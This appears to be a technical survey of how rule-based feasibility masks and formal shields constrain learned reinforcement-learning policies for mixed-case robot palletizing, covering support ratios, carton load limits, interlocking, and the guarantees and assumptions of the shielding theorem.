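# Rule-Based Safety Checks Around Learned Robot Palletizing Policies

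## The palletizing task, the learned policy and the check around it

Palletizing means stacking boxes on a pallet, a flat platform that a forklift can lift, for storage or transport. A factory that ships a single product can repeat one stacking pattern, but a warehouse that supplies shops has to vary the pattern because each order combines boxes of different sizes and weights. Stacking these mixed orders is called mixed-case palletizing, and the stack still has to be dense, upright and undamaged. People have long done this by eye, and robot arms with suction grippers now do some of it.

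Many research systems use a neural network, called the placement policy, to choose where each item goes, and a fixed program, called the feasibility check, to accept or reject each proposed placement. Learned placement is also used commercially. *Effective Online 3D Bin Packing with Lookahead Parcels* (2026) reports that a trained model chooses the spot for each parcel at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, and that each robot arm there packs at least 1,500 parcels a day.

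### Why the problem is hard, and why learning helps

Packing boxes into a container is NP-hard even when every box is known in advance, meaning that no known algorithm finds the best arrangement in a manageable time as the number of boxes grows. Planners therefore settle for good arrangements, and even those can take a while to find. *Hierarchical Option-Based Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Three-Dimensional Bin Packing* (Allegrini, 2026) compared a trained network with a genetic algorithm already in industrial use, which searches by repeatedly recombining and altering its best plans so far. The genetic algorithm packed slightly more densely, but the network was nearly 300 times faster, taking about 2.5 seconds per order.

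In online packing, the robot does not have the full list of boxes in advance. *Online 3D Bin Packing with Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, She and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the robot sees only the next box, must place it at once and may not move it afterwards. The robot may therefore put a box in the only gap that would have fit a larger box arriving later. It may also have many actions to choose from. *Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the robot choose among five waiting boxes, six orientations and a 25 by 25 grid of positions, which makes 18,750 possible actions at every step.

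Nobody can label the right answer for each of those steps, since the quality of a placement shows only once later boxes have arrived, so the policy is trained by reinforcement learning, which doesn't need labels. A policy here is a function that takes the current stack and the next box and returns a probability for every position. After each placement, the training program gives a number called a reward. Zhao and colleagues set it to ten times the box's share of the container's volume. If the box could not be placed, the reward was zero and the attempt ended. The policy packs a container, and the program adds up the rewards and updates the network to make positions that led to high totals more probable. After enough repetitions, the policy favors positions that leave room for later boxes, although no programmer wrote that rule. Training took Zhao and colleagues about 16 hours, and the trained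 policy then made each decision in under 10 milliseconds.

The repetitions happen in simulation because a policy that is still learning would wreck many real stacks. Testing a finished policy on hardware is also expensive, so *RoboBPP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulated packing station for comparing methods. Simulators vary widely in what they include. The training environment of Zhao and colleagues only adds each new box's height to a table and computes no forces. Zhang and colleagues use a physics engine in which soft boxes deform under load, but they leave out the arm, so each box appears at its target. RoboBPP includes the arm and the conveyor, but fixes the box to the suction cup with a simplified attachment instead of modeling suction.

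### One placement, step by step

In this example, the pallet has 10 by 10 cells and a height limit of 10 units, the size that Zhao and colleagues used. Four boxes, each 3 by 5 cells and 4 units tall, already fill columns 0 to 5. The height map, which records the current height of the stack at each cell, therefore holds a 4 in those 60 cells and a 0 in the 40 cells of columns 6 to 9. The next box is 4 by 4 cells and 3 units tall. To keep the example short, the robot may not turn it. The cell under the box's front-left corner identifies a placement, so there are 100 candidates.

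The feasibility check tests every placement and writes a mask, a table with a one for each allowed placement and a zero for each forbidden one. The box would stick out past the edge of the pallet in 51 cells. Of the other 49, 21 are in columns 3, 4 and 5, where the box would straddle the drop from the stack to the bare pallet, with 75, 50 or 25 percent of its base supported. The support rule of Zhao and colleagues, which uses corners as well as area, forbids all 21. The mask therefore has 28 ones and 72 zeros.

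Suppose the policy has put all its probability on five cells:

| Corner cell (column, row) | Under the box | Policy's probability | Mask | Masked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | edge of the stack, 75% support | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | bare pallet | 0.30 | 1 | 0.60 |
| (0, 0) | tops of boxes | 0.15 | 1 | 0.30 |
| (8, 0) | partly beyond the pallet | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | tops of boxes | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 |

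The last column multiplies each probability by its mask entry and divides by the sum of all such products:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, m(s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, m(s,b)}$$

Here *s* is the state (the height map and the next box), *a* is a placement, *b* runs over all placements, π is the policy's probability and *m* is the mask entry. The sum is 0.50, so the probability of every allowed placement doubles. *SHORE* (Shi and Majewicz Fey, 2026) uses the same formula, written in terms of the network's raw scores. If the draw is (6, 0), sixteen cells of the height map change from 0 to 3, and the reward is 10 × 48/1000, or 0.48.

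The mask ruled out (3, 0), the placement the policy ranked highest. On rigid, level boxes, the box would probably have stayed put there, because its center lies above the supported part of its base. The support test in *SHORE* would also have accepted the placement, since it requires only that more than half the base be supported. A zero in the mask means that the placement failed one particular rule, and the same cell may get a one under another published rule.

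### When no placement passes

If every mask entry is zero, the formula divides by zero. Shi and Majewicz Fey define their policy only for states with at least one allowed placement. Practical code usually hides the problem. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes replacing the raw score of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as minus 100 million, before applying the softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. This reduces the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero only if at least one valid action remains, a condition that *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states explicitly. If all 100 cells have the same large negative score, the softmax returns 1/100 for each, and the program picks a forbidden placement at random. The code therefore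 has to test for an empty mask before it draws a placement.

What it does next is the fallback. In most simulations the attempt just ends, which muddies the results: as Shi and Majewicz Fey point out, such an ending can mean that no box fits any more, or that the filter refused placements that would have held. A warehouse still has a box on the conveyor. Its options are these:

- Turn the box, or try another one from a small waiting area, the buffer. Five boxes is a pragmatic upper limit for the buffer in most industrial settings, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Task Planners for Robotic Palletization* (2024). Both moves can save space and both take time, a trade that Sarawgi, Manyar and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Space-Time Efficient Online 3D Bin Packing*, train a policy to weigh.
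- Set the box aside and try it again later, as long as the buffer has room.
- Rearrange the stack. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online 3D Bin Packing with Fast Stability Validation and Stable Rearrangement Planning*, search for a short series of moves that takes some boxes off, fits the new one in and puts the others back, with the stability rule in force throughout.
- Close the pallet and start an empty one. In Allegrini's set-up a closed pallet never reopens, so the price is whatever space was left.
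- Stop and call a person.

All five leave the rule unchanged. It is also easy to loosen the rule without noticing. *Operationally Guided Placement-Aware Learning for Industrial Online 3D Bin Packing* (Poolavaram, Chugh and Dorn, 2026) describes a program that fills its list of candidates in passes that require 95, then 80, then 65 percent support under the box, followed by a last pass with no minimum. Those late candidates must still pass separate checks on geometry and stability. But the percentages are preferences, so 65 percent is not a guaranteed minimum.

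### Computed masks, learned masks and penalties

Three quite different designs keep a policy away from bad placements, and papers often describe them in nearly the same words.

A computed mask comes from written rules, as in the example. In Gao and colleagues' system, a generator proposes positions, a stability module discards those that fail its geometric test, and the policy picks from the rest. The same height map and box always give the same mask, and an engineer can trace a rejected position to the condition it failed.

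A learned mask comes from a second neural network, trained to predict which placements will hold. Zhang and colleagues built one because simple geometric rules ignore stiffness, and a box with its whole base supported still falls if the box beneath it is too soft. They tried boxes across the pallet in parallel simulators, recorded which stayed up and trained the network on the results. When their system runs, it moves the policy's choice to the nearest point that the network marks as stable. A trained network with fixed weights also gives the same output for identical input, so repeatability alone does not distinguish it from a computed mask. Unlike a computed mask, however, it has no stated condition that every accepted placement is known to satisfy.

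The 2020 system of Zhao and colleagues, an early and much-cited case of masking in this field, falls in between. Rules compute the correct mask, a network learns to imitate it, and the imitation guides the policy during training. Forbidden cells get a value of about 0.001 instead of zero because training went better that way. If 0.001 replaces the zeros in the worked example, the two forbidden cells together have about one chance in a thousand of being chosen. Zhao and colleagues found that 99.5 percent of the resulting placements were legitimate. That rate is excellent for a packing algorithm, but for a veto it means one breach of the rule in 200 boxes, or seven or eight a day at the pace of a JD Logistics arm.

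Newer work has made learned masks more attractive without changing this. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents in computer-game environments with an exact mask, then replaced it with a learned predictor, and the average score fell only from 43.9 to 43.2. But an average score is the wrong measure for a safety check, because an invalid move in a game may do nothing, whereas a bad placement can bring down the stack. *SHORE* deliberately moves further from a veto. It keeps a computed mask for fit and support but uses its learned stability estimate only to weight the options, so the policy can accept some risk of collapse to pack more volume.

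With a penalty, the training program subtracts points from the reward for a forbidden action, to teach the policy to avoid it. Huang and Ontañón compared this with masking in a strategy game where agents gather resources. On the largest map the masked agents averaged 40 points, and the penalized ones never got above 0.5, whatever the size of the penalty. Zabounidis and colleagues offer an explanation. Each penalty lowers the probability of an action where it is invalid, and because the network uses the same parameters in every situation, the probability also drops in situations the agent has not yet reached, where the action may be the right one. A palletizing policy could likewise become less likely to use a corner that is off limits for most of the build, even when a box can finally go there, though their experiments did not include packing.

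A penalty has a more basic safety problem: after training, nothing remains that could block a placement. The same is true of a mask that an operator switches off. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from agents trained with it, the average on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17, and invalid selections came back in large numbers because the agents had never needed to learn the rules. A veto has to run on every placement for as long as the robot works, whatever else shaped the policy. Designs can also be combined. Poolavaram and colleagues use a hard mask together with reward terms that discourage overhang and overloading. Of the three designs, only the computed mask is a deterministic check against stated rules.

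### What "safe" can mean on a pallet

The stack may fall while the robot is building it. This is the harm that packing research measures, usually by checking whether boxes move. In *SHORE*, the simulator releases a box 2 millimeters above its target, runs for 80 milliseconds and counts a failure if any box in the stack has shifted more than a set distance.

A stack that passes the check may still arrive damaged. Cartons at the bottom can give way under the weight above them, and a load that is stable in the warehouse can slide when the truck brakes, which 80 milliseconds of simulated rest does not test. Allegrini's review of packing constraints treats load-bearing limits separately from stability, and divides stability into static stability under gravity and dynamic stability under the inertial forces of transport.

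A falling box can also injure a person, so better placements reduce the risk of injury somewhat. But the robot arm can strike someone even when every box on the pallet is stable, and the mask contains no information about where people are. Fences, scanners and emergency stops address that hazard, and rules about support polygons can't replace them.

How useful a computed mask is against the first harm, and against the parts of the second that rules can express, depends on two questions. One is whether such rules can act as a shield, a runtime component that blocks or replaces actions so that a stated property always holds, given a correct model. A rule that examines only the new box could allow a placement that tips something two layers down, or lead to a state where no placement is allowed. The other is whether the guarantee still holds on a real robot, where the height map comes from a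 camera, the box's weight may be unknown, and the gripper releases the box slightly to one side of the planned spot.

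## The rules in palletizing software: support, load limits and interlocking

Planning software checked support, weight and stacking pattern long before anyone trained a neural network to stack boxes. *Container Loading Problems* (Bortfeldt and Wäscher, 2012) reviews 158 papers on loading containers and pallets, published between 1980 and 2011, and classifies their constraints. A feasibility check for a learned policy can use most of these constraints. Some require only the height map, others require the weight and strength of every box in the stack, and a few can't be checked definitively until the pallet is finished.

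### Binding rules and scored ones

Bortfeldt and Wäscher call a constraint hard if a load that violates it is not a valid solution, and soft if the planner tolerates some violation. Only a hard constraint can act as a veto. Most constraints in their survey were hard, and they suggest this may be because hard constraints are easier to build into an algorithm. All 22 papers that limited the total weight treated the limit as hard, as did most of the 24 that limited the load on a single box. An even spread of weight over the floor was a soft goal. Only 59 papers addressed stability. Some authors left it out, arguing that a tightly packed load is stable anyway, which is more plausible for a full container with walls than for a pallet.

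*Models and Solution Methods for the Pallet Loading Problem* (Yildiz, 2018) names four requirements of the palletizing industry: support under each item, load bearing, the order in which items reach the packing area, and a limit on the pallet's total weight. Yildiz's planner, built on data from an industrial partner, enforces all four. The list does not include interlocking. *The Pallet Loading Problem* (Gzara, Elhedhli and Yildiz, 2020) also calls support and load bearing essential in practice, although the textbook packing problem includes neither.

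A hard rule can still have an adjustable threshold. *A Fast Optimization Approach*, a 2024 paper on real air-cargo loads, describes a planner that accepts an item if it touches something below and a minimum share of its base is supported, counting padding as support. Four supported corners also suffice. Users who can edit the minimum can in effect switch the rule off by setting it to zero, since any item that touches something below would then pass. The planner also places nothing on top of items labeled "non-stackable", which works only if the labels are correct.

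Other planners use scores for some of the properties that these planners enforce as rules. *Solving Pallet loading Problem with Real-World Constraints* (2023) requires support from below and from the side, then gives higher scores to positions where the box lines up with its neighbors to form a larger flat surface. *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* (2025), which trains a packing policy, lists load balance among its constraints but measures it with an objective score.

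The system of Poolavaram and colleagues is harder to classify because it is unclear whether it vetoes an overload or only discourages it, and a safety argument would depend on which it does. For each candidate placement, the system computes the ratio of the load on the boxes below to the load they may carry. The network receives this ratio as an input, along with a flag for overload. In the reward, the overload penalty has a weight of 0.35, compared with 1.25 for added density. In the general definition, the mask covers operational constraints, but in the detailed description it removes only empty rows, forbidden orientations and geometrically invalid positions.

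In some products, a person sets the pattern in advance. With Robotiq's *Palletizing software*, which the company says has nearly 1,000 installed units, a technician or trained operator creates a "recipe" for each product. The company describes AI that plans collision-free paths for the arm and a force sensor that detects contact between boxes before release. The company doesn't describe any check on support, load limits or interlocking, so whoever writes the recipe presumably has to know those rules.

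### Support: how much of the base, and which part

The support ratio is the share of a box's base that rests on something. On a height map, the program finds the highest cell under the box, which is the level where the box comes to rest, and counts the cells that reach that level:

$$s = \frac{|\{c \in F : h_{\max} - H(c) \le \tau\}|}{|F|}$$

Here *F* is the set of cells under the box, *H(c)* is the height of the stack at cell *c*, *h*max is the greatest height in *F*, and τ is a tolerance, included because cardboard boxes are never perfectly level. *Three-Dimensional Bin Packing and Mixed-Case Palletization* (Elhedhli, Gzara and Yildiz, 2019) groups boxes into one layer if their heights agree within 5 millimeters, which it describes as an industry standard. Yildiz treats two neighboring boxes as one continuous surface if their heights differ by up to 10 millimeters.

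Items also differ in how much of their top can bear weight. In the industrial data behind Yildiz's thesis, about 87 percent of items could bear weight across the whole top. Another 12 percent could bear it only along the edges, on a rim that the planner assumes is 27 millimeters wide. A height map computed from outer dimensions shows both types as solid.

Published rules set different thresholds. Zhao and colleagues accept a placement with over 60 percent of the base and all four corners supported, with over 80 percent and three corners, or with over 95 percent regardless of corners. The industry guideline, as Yildiz reports it, is 70 percent of the base or all four corners. GOPT, an earlier packing policy whose test Shi and Majewicz Fey reuse in *SHORE*, needs more than half the base, or a box center that lies inside the support polygon. The rules disagree on quite ordinary placements:

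| How the box rests | Support ratio | Corners | Zhao and colleagues | Industry guideline | GOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corner over a hole | 85% | 3 | accept | accept | accept |
| Over the edge of the stack | 75% | 2 | reject | accept | accept |
| Like a bridge, on its two ends | 50% | 4 | reject | accept | accept |
| Almost half over the edge | 51% | 2 | reject | reject | accept |
| On small patches at opposite corners | 8% | 2 | reject | reject | accept |

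The 75 percent case is the edge placement that the mask removed in the earlier worked example. In the last row, a box with a base of 10 by 10 cells rests on two patches of 2 by 2 cells.

In exact geometry, the area condition in GOPT's test is redundant. Any straight line through the center of a rectangle cuts it into equal halves, so a support polygon that does not contain the center can cover at most half of the base. If more than half of the base has support, the center must therefore be inside the polygon. By the same reasoning, GOPT's test is the loosest of the three, because every placement that passes either of the others also passes it.

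The stricter rules allow for uneven contents. Zhao and colleagues describe their rule as conservative and simplified, and adopted it because the distribution of mass inside a box is normally unknown. When all four corners are supported, the support polygon is the whole base, so the center of mass can be anywhere above it. When 75 percent of the base is supported and the rest hangs over an edge, the center of mass can be up to a quarter of the box's width off center before the box tips. At 51 percent, the limit is 1 percent of the width, which a half-empty carton with one heavy item could easily exceed.

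Support thresholds in the literature also depend on what happens to the pallet after loading. Almost half the papers on stability in Bortfeldt and Wäscher's survey required support under each box's entire base. Hemminki and colleagues, cited in the survey, considered 70 percent enough for pallets that workers wrap in plastic foil before shipping. But the foil goes on after the last box, so a robot's stack has to stay stable without it during loading.

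A strict support rule can be enforced without using more pallets. Elhedhli and colleagues planned two orders with and without the 70 percent rule, and the smaller order took one pallet and the larger one eight in both cases. Every box met the threshold when the rule was enforced, compared with 72 of 100 boxes in the smaller order and 826 of 1,000 in the larger one when it wasn't. Their planner had the full order in advance and could shift boxes within a layer to increase the contact area. A robot that sees one box at a time can't do this, so enforcing the rule in online packing would probably require extra pallets.

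All these tests check only the contact under the new box. Shi and Majewicz Fey point out that passing one does not predict whether the stack will hold.

### Load limits: following the weight down

The crudest load rule relies on a label, such as "fragile". Bortfeldt and Wäscher found that some planners put nothing on top of fragile boxes, some allow only other fragile boxes on top of them, and some cap the number of boxes in a pile. Another common rule places heavier boxes below lighter ones. This is easy to check but ignores the total weight on each box. A pile of boxes weighing 10, 9, 8 and 7 kilograms from bottom to top satisfies the rule, but the bottom box carries 24 kilograms.

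A limit in kilograms handles this better. Yildiz's data give each item a load capacity per square meter, and the planner multiplies it by the item's top area to get its limit in kilograms. Capacities of 250 and 2,000 kilograms per square meter both recur in the data. A box 40 by 30 centimeters may carry 30 kilograms at the lower capacity and 240 kilograms at the higher one.

To compare such limits with actual loads, the planner treats the pallet as a network in which each box passes weight to the boxes it rests on:

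$$L_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,(m_i + L_i) \le b_j$$

*L* is the load on top of a box, *m* is the box's own weight and *b* is its load limit. The share *p*ij is the fraction of box *i*'s contact area that lies on box *j*, so the shares of each box add up to one. When the robot proposes a placement, the program adds the new box to the network, works downward to update the load on every box that would carry some of its weight, and refuses the placement if any limit would be exceeded. The check is fast because the program doesn't need to recheck the other boxes on the pallet.

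Suppose box C weighs 20 kilograms and is 40 centimeters long. Its left half rests on box A and the last 5 centimeters at its right end rest on box B, with a gap of 15 centimeters between A and B. All the boxes are equally wide. C has a support ratio of 62.5 percent and four supported corners, so it satisfies even the rule of Zhao and colleagues. The robot now wants to put box D, which weighs 10 kilograms, on the middle of C. A may carry up to 40 kilograms and B up to 10.

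D touches only C, but A and B have to hold the extra weight. C has 25 centimeters of contact, 80 percent of it on A and 20 percent on B. The formula gives a load of 24 kilograms on A and 6 on B, and the program accepts the placement.

The law of the lever gives a different answer. Suppose A and B each push up at the middle of their contact strips, 10 and 37.5 centimeters from C's left end. The combined weight of C and D acts at 20 centimeters, so B must carry (20 − 10)/(37.5 − 10), or 36 percent, of the 30 kilograms. That is 10.9 kilograms, which is over its limit. Nothing forces the push to act at the middle of a strip, either:

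| Where A and B push up on C | Load on A (kg) | Load on B (kg) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified, shared by contact area | 24.0 | 6.0 | accept |
| At the middle of each strip | 19.1 | 10.9 | reject |
| At C's left end and B's inner edge | 12.9 | 17.1 | reject |
| At A's inner edge only | 30.0 | 0 | accept |

Every row satisfies the laws of balance for some arrangement of forces, so those laws alone don't determine which row is correct. That depends on how the boxes deform and which of them is slightly taller. Sharing the load by contact area assumes uniform pressure, which could not hold C level here because most of the contact lies to the left of its center.

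Bortfeldt and Wäscher note that a stiff lid spreads a load across the whole box, while soft cardboard passes it more or less straight down. A carton can also take more weight on its edges than in the middle of its top, so a limit per square meter is an approximation. Small differences in height matter a good deal too. In *Influence of the Arrangement of Corrugated Board Flap Boxes*, Kmita-Fudalej and Budzyński (2025) crushed stacks of boxes in a press and saw one corner buckle early in some stacks. They suggest that this corner stood slightly higher than the others and so took more than its share of the load.

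The height tolerance from the support rule makes this worse. Dunno and Ge (2021), in *Influence of Pallet Pattern on Top to Bottom Compression Performance*, found that a common type of carton had shortened by 0.38 inches, just under 10 millimeters, when it failed. Suppose a box lies across two such cartons, one 10 millimeters shorter than the other, with the box's center over the taller one. A program with Yildiz's tolerance would assume that both cartons carry part of the load, but the taller one might fail before the shorter one carried anything. A more cautious program could assume that each carton carries the most that balance allows, 17.1 kilograms for B in the example, but it would refuse many placements that would have held.

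### Where the limit comes from

A carton's load limit usually starts from a box compression test, in which a press squeezes an empty, closed box between two flat plates until it fails and records the greatest force. Dunno and Ge tested ten boxes, each 19.5 by 13 by 12 inches, in each of two board grades after conditioning them at 23 °C and 50 percent humidity. The lighter grade held 637 pounds on average and the heavier grade 878. The weakest box of the lighter grade failed at 577 pounds, so a limit set at the average would be too high for some boxes.

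A manufacturer can also estimate the figure from the board. Kmita-Fudalej and Budzyński call McKee's formula, published in 1963, the industry's most popular method. Its simplified form is:

$$\mathrm{BCT} \approx 5.87 \times \mathrm{ECT} \times \sqrt{P\,t}$$

BCT is the result of the box compression test. ECT is the edge crush strength, the force per inch that a strip of the board withstands on its edge. *P* is the perimeter of the box and *t* the thickness of the board. Dunno and Ge's lighter boxes have a nominal edge crush strength of 32 pounds per inch, a perimeter of 65 inches and board 0.154 inches thick, which gives an estimate of 594 pounds. The estimate for the heavier grade is 851 pounds. Both are within 7 percent of the measured averages.

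A pallet in a warehouse is a much harsher place than the press, so packaging engineers multiply the test result by a series of reduction factors:

$$b = \mathrm{BCT} \times f_{\text{humidity}} \times f_{\text{time}} \times f_{\text{overhang}} \times f_{\text{pattern}}$$

- **Humidity.** Damp air softens the board, and a cold store or a rainy loading dock is a long way from 50 percent humidity.
- **Storage time.** Cardboard under a constant load slowly gives way. At the speed Dunno and Ge used, the press crushed a box of the lighter grade in about 45 seconds, while a loaded pallet may stand for weeks.
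- **Overhang.** A box that sticks out past the pallet has nothing under part of its walls, a problem that Horvath and Molina (2025), in *Effect of Pallet Overhang on Box Compression Strength*, studied for the corrugated-box industry. A mask that forbids every position beyond the pallet's edge removes this loss, though not the similar one where a box overhangs another box.
- **Stacking pattern.** Boxes in straight columns are stronger than boxes that lie across one another. The factors that the industry long used, according to the Fibre Box Association's *The Tech Box*, are a loss of 0 to 8 percent for aligned columns and 40 to 60 percent for interlocked layers.

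The weight a carton can support also depends on its contents and orientation. A carton packed tight with something solid can carry more than a half-empty one, and a carton on its side has a different strength from an upright one. Only two of the 158 papers that Bortfeldt and Wäscher reviewed gave a box a separate load limit for each vertical orientation. A policy that may turn boxes onto any face needs three limits per box, or a rule against tipping them.

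Of these factors, the stacking pattern is the hardest for a placement check to handle. Humidity and storage time depend on the warehouse, and an operator can set them once for a whole shift, but the pattern depends on where the robot puts each box. A box can lose nearly half its strength when the robot lays another box across it instead of stacking them in a straight column. A planner such as Yildiz's stores a single capacity for each item, so it can calculate the load correctly and still compare it with a limit that is too high for the placement being checked.

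### Interlocking, and what it costs

Interlocking ties a load together by laying boxes across the seams of the layer below. Bortfeldt and Wäscher report three criteria that Carpenter and Dowsland proposed for it in 1985. Each box should touch the pallet or at least two boxes below it. At least a set percentage of each box's base should be supported. No seam that runs straight through the stack should be longer than a set percentage of the stack's length or width. A simpler measure is the average number of boxes directly beneath each box above the floor layer, which is one in a load of perfect columns. In the earlier worked example, a box at cell (0, 0) would rest on two boxes and a box at (2, 3) on four.

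Without interlocking, nothing connects tall columns, so they can lean apart, and the load tends to be unstable. Interlocking the layers can also reduce bending in the pallet. Molina measured up to 53 percent less bending in *Investigation of Pallet Stacking Pattern on Unit Load Bridging*.

Interlocking weakens a stack under compression because the corners of a carton carry most of its load. In a column, every corner stands on another corner, whereas in an interlocked layer many corners rest partway along a wall or on the lid flaps of the boxes below. When Kmita-Fudalej and Budzyński crushed interlocked boxes, the walls of the lower layer buckled between their own corners and the points where the upper corners pressed down. They tested eight empty boxes in two layers, and the columns held 3,356 newtons more than the interlocked arrangement, a difference of roughly 35 percent.

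They also collect older results by Kellicutt, Hillenius and Ievens, all for a thicker type of board. Dunno and Ge used a stack closer to a real pallet load, with 28 boxes, each weighted with a bag of salt to about 45 pounds, in four layers. The table compares the strength of each stack with that of single boxes, and then compares the two patterns.

| Test | Loss in columns | Loss when interlocked | Interlocked compared with columns |
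|---|---|---|---|
| Kellicutt (1963) | 18% | 55% | 45% weaker |
| Hillenius (1970) | 5% | 49% | 46% weaker |
| Ievens (1975) | – | – | 45% weaker |
| Dunno and Ge, lighter board | 12% | over 44% | over 36% weaker |
| Dunno and Ge, heavier board | 20% | over 44% | over 30% weaker |
| Kmita-Fudalej and Budzyński | – | – | about 35% weaker |

The figures for Dunno and Ge's interlocked stacks are lower bounds on the strength lost, because they come from columns that the researchers deliberately misaligned, and the interlocked stacks were weaker still. The trade publication Material Handling 24/7 reports that the interlocked results agreed with the industry's existing factors, while the columns lost more strength than those factors allow.

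In their misaligned columns, Dunno and Ge shifted alternate layers by 0.75 inches, or 19 millimeters, along the diagonal. This reduced strength by about a third compared with a straight column. Rha (1996) had found the same pattern: offsets reduced stacking strength by between 20 and 64 percent, and the first 5 percent of lost contact area did the most damage. A shift of that size would have little effect on the result of a support check. A box that has slid 19 millimeters in each direction on an identical one of this size still has about 90 percent of its base supported, with one corner resting on the box below, so it passes the industry guideline comfortably.

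Load limits and interlocking therefore conflict. Dunno and Ge's lighter box, at the bottom of a four-layer stack, would carry three boxes of 44.6 pounds each, or 134 pounds in all. Assuming that humidity and storage time together halve its strength, the industry's factors leave it a limit of 293 to 319 pounds in straight columns, more than twice the load. In interlocked layers the limit falls to between 127 and 191 pounds, and the box may or may not hold. A rule requiring interlocking everywhere could make the load limit impossible to meet, and a tight load limit would push the robot back toward columns.

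One compromise is to build columns at the bottom, where the load is greatest, and interlock the layers near the top. Dunno and Ge tested such a hybrid, and according to Material Handling 24/7 the results suggest that it preserves some of the strength. But all these tests used identical boxes. On a mixed-case pallet, corners rarely line up even when the robot stacks in columns, because the corners of a small box rest on the lid of the larger box below. The tests don't show how much strength a mixed stack loses, so a factor from the interlocked end of the range is the safer guess.

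### What one placement can settle

Interlocking is also poorly suited to a check that accepts or rejects each box individually. A program can test whether a new box touches two boxes below it, but making this a hard rule forbids every column, including those at the bottom of the hybrid pattern, and forbids placing a small box in the middle of a large one. On a mixed pallet, the rule could leave the mask empty while many sound positions remain.

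Checking that every box above the floor layer rests on two others does not guarantee an interlocked load. If a pallet has a straight seam down the middle and a brick pattern on either side, every placement passes this check, but the load can still split along the seam. Only the limit on seam length catches this, and seam length has to be measured across the whole stack.

Support, load and interlocking checks differ in how later placements affect them. Once a box is in place, its support ratio stays the same as long as nothing moves. The load on it can only grow, so a program that rechecks the boxes underneath at every placement will reject a box that would overload them, provided its weights, load shares and limits are right. The next box may bridge a seam or lengthen it, so the result of an interlocking check halfway through a layer may be wrong two boxes later. Interlocking is therefore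 better handled in the policy's reward or in a final inspection of the plan than in the mask.

| Rule | Data it needs | Can the program decide it one box at a time? |
|---|---|---|
| Support ratio and corners | Box dimensions, height map, height tolerance | Yes |
| Center inside the support polygon | The same, plus the box's center of mass | Yes, for the new box only |
| Fragile and non-stackable labels | A correct label on every box below | Yes |
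| Total weight of the pallet | Weight of every box | Yes, with a running total |
| Load limit with a fixed capacity | Weight and capacity of every box, contact shares | Yes, if it rechecks every box underneath; the shares are an estimate |
| Load limit adjusted for pattern | The same, plus corner alignment, humidity and storage time | Yes, if it also recalculates the capacities underneath; no measured factor for mixed boxes |
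| Even weight distribution | Weight and position of every box | No; the first box in a corner would fail |
| At least two boxes beneath each box | Position of every box | Yes, but it rules out columns |
| Maximum seam length | The finished pattern | No; later boxes can close or lengthen a seam |

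## What the shielding theorem guarantees and what it assumes

A program that approves boxes one at a time can leave a stack with only bad moves remaining. Shielding addresses this problem using ideas from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shielding to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) and proved the theorem that later work builds on.

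### Specification, model and game

The construction needs two inputs, a safety specification and an abstraction. The safety specification describes what must never happen, in a form where every violation shows up after finitely many steps. "No box ever falls" qualifies because a fall happens at a definite moment. A requirement that every pallet eventually gets finished doesn't qualify, because however long a pallet has been left half built, the robot might still finish it. The abstraction is a simplified model that lists, for each state and action, all the states that could follow. It needs no probabilities and leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety.

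Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-liter water tank as an example. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second, up to 1 liter per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A controller that checked only the current level might open the valve at 95 liters, and the tank could overflow before the valve was free to close. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters because the level can rise by 6 liters in three seconds.

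To find such limits, a program treats the specification and the model as a game. The environment picks any event that the model permits, the system picks an action, and the system loses if it reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview, describes how to compute this region backwards. The program marks the unsafe states, then marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked one, and repeats the second step until it finds no new states. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system inside it.

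A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield removes the unsafe actions, and the policy chooses among the rest. This is masking, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that supplies this kind of shield as a yes or no for every action. A post-posed shield lets a safe choice through and replaces an unsafe one. It works even with a finished policy that has no input for a mask, and if the policy ranks its options, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. Zhang and colleagues also correct the choice afterwards, but their learned mask is not a winning region, so the theorem doesn't cover their system.

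The theorem assumes that play starts in the winning region and that the model covers everything the real system can do. If both assumptions hold, the shielded system never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the policy, and the shield always leaves at least one action. This follows because a permitted action leads only to states in the winning region, the real next state is among them, and every state in the region has a permitted action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if, in the model, the environment could then force a violation.

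The theorem assumes that the model includes every event that happens in the real system. The model may also include events that never happen, though this leaves the policy less freedom. If the real system does something the model doesn't allow, the construction counts the rest of the game as won, because a shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. The theorem guarantees nothing from that point on, even if the stack still looks fine.

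### The pallet as a safety game

In palletizing, the opponent chooses the next box. In *Adjustable Robust Reinforcement Learning for Online 3D Bin Packing*, Pan, Chen and Lin (2023) trained an opponent to move one of the visible boxes on the conveyor to the front, so that the packing policy would waste as much space as possible. They wanted policies that pack well even when the boxes arrive in an unlucky order. In a safety game, the opponent tries to bring the stack down instead, and the game covers every possible sequence, not only those a trained attacker finds.

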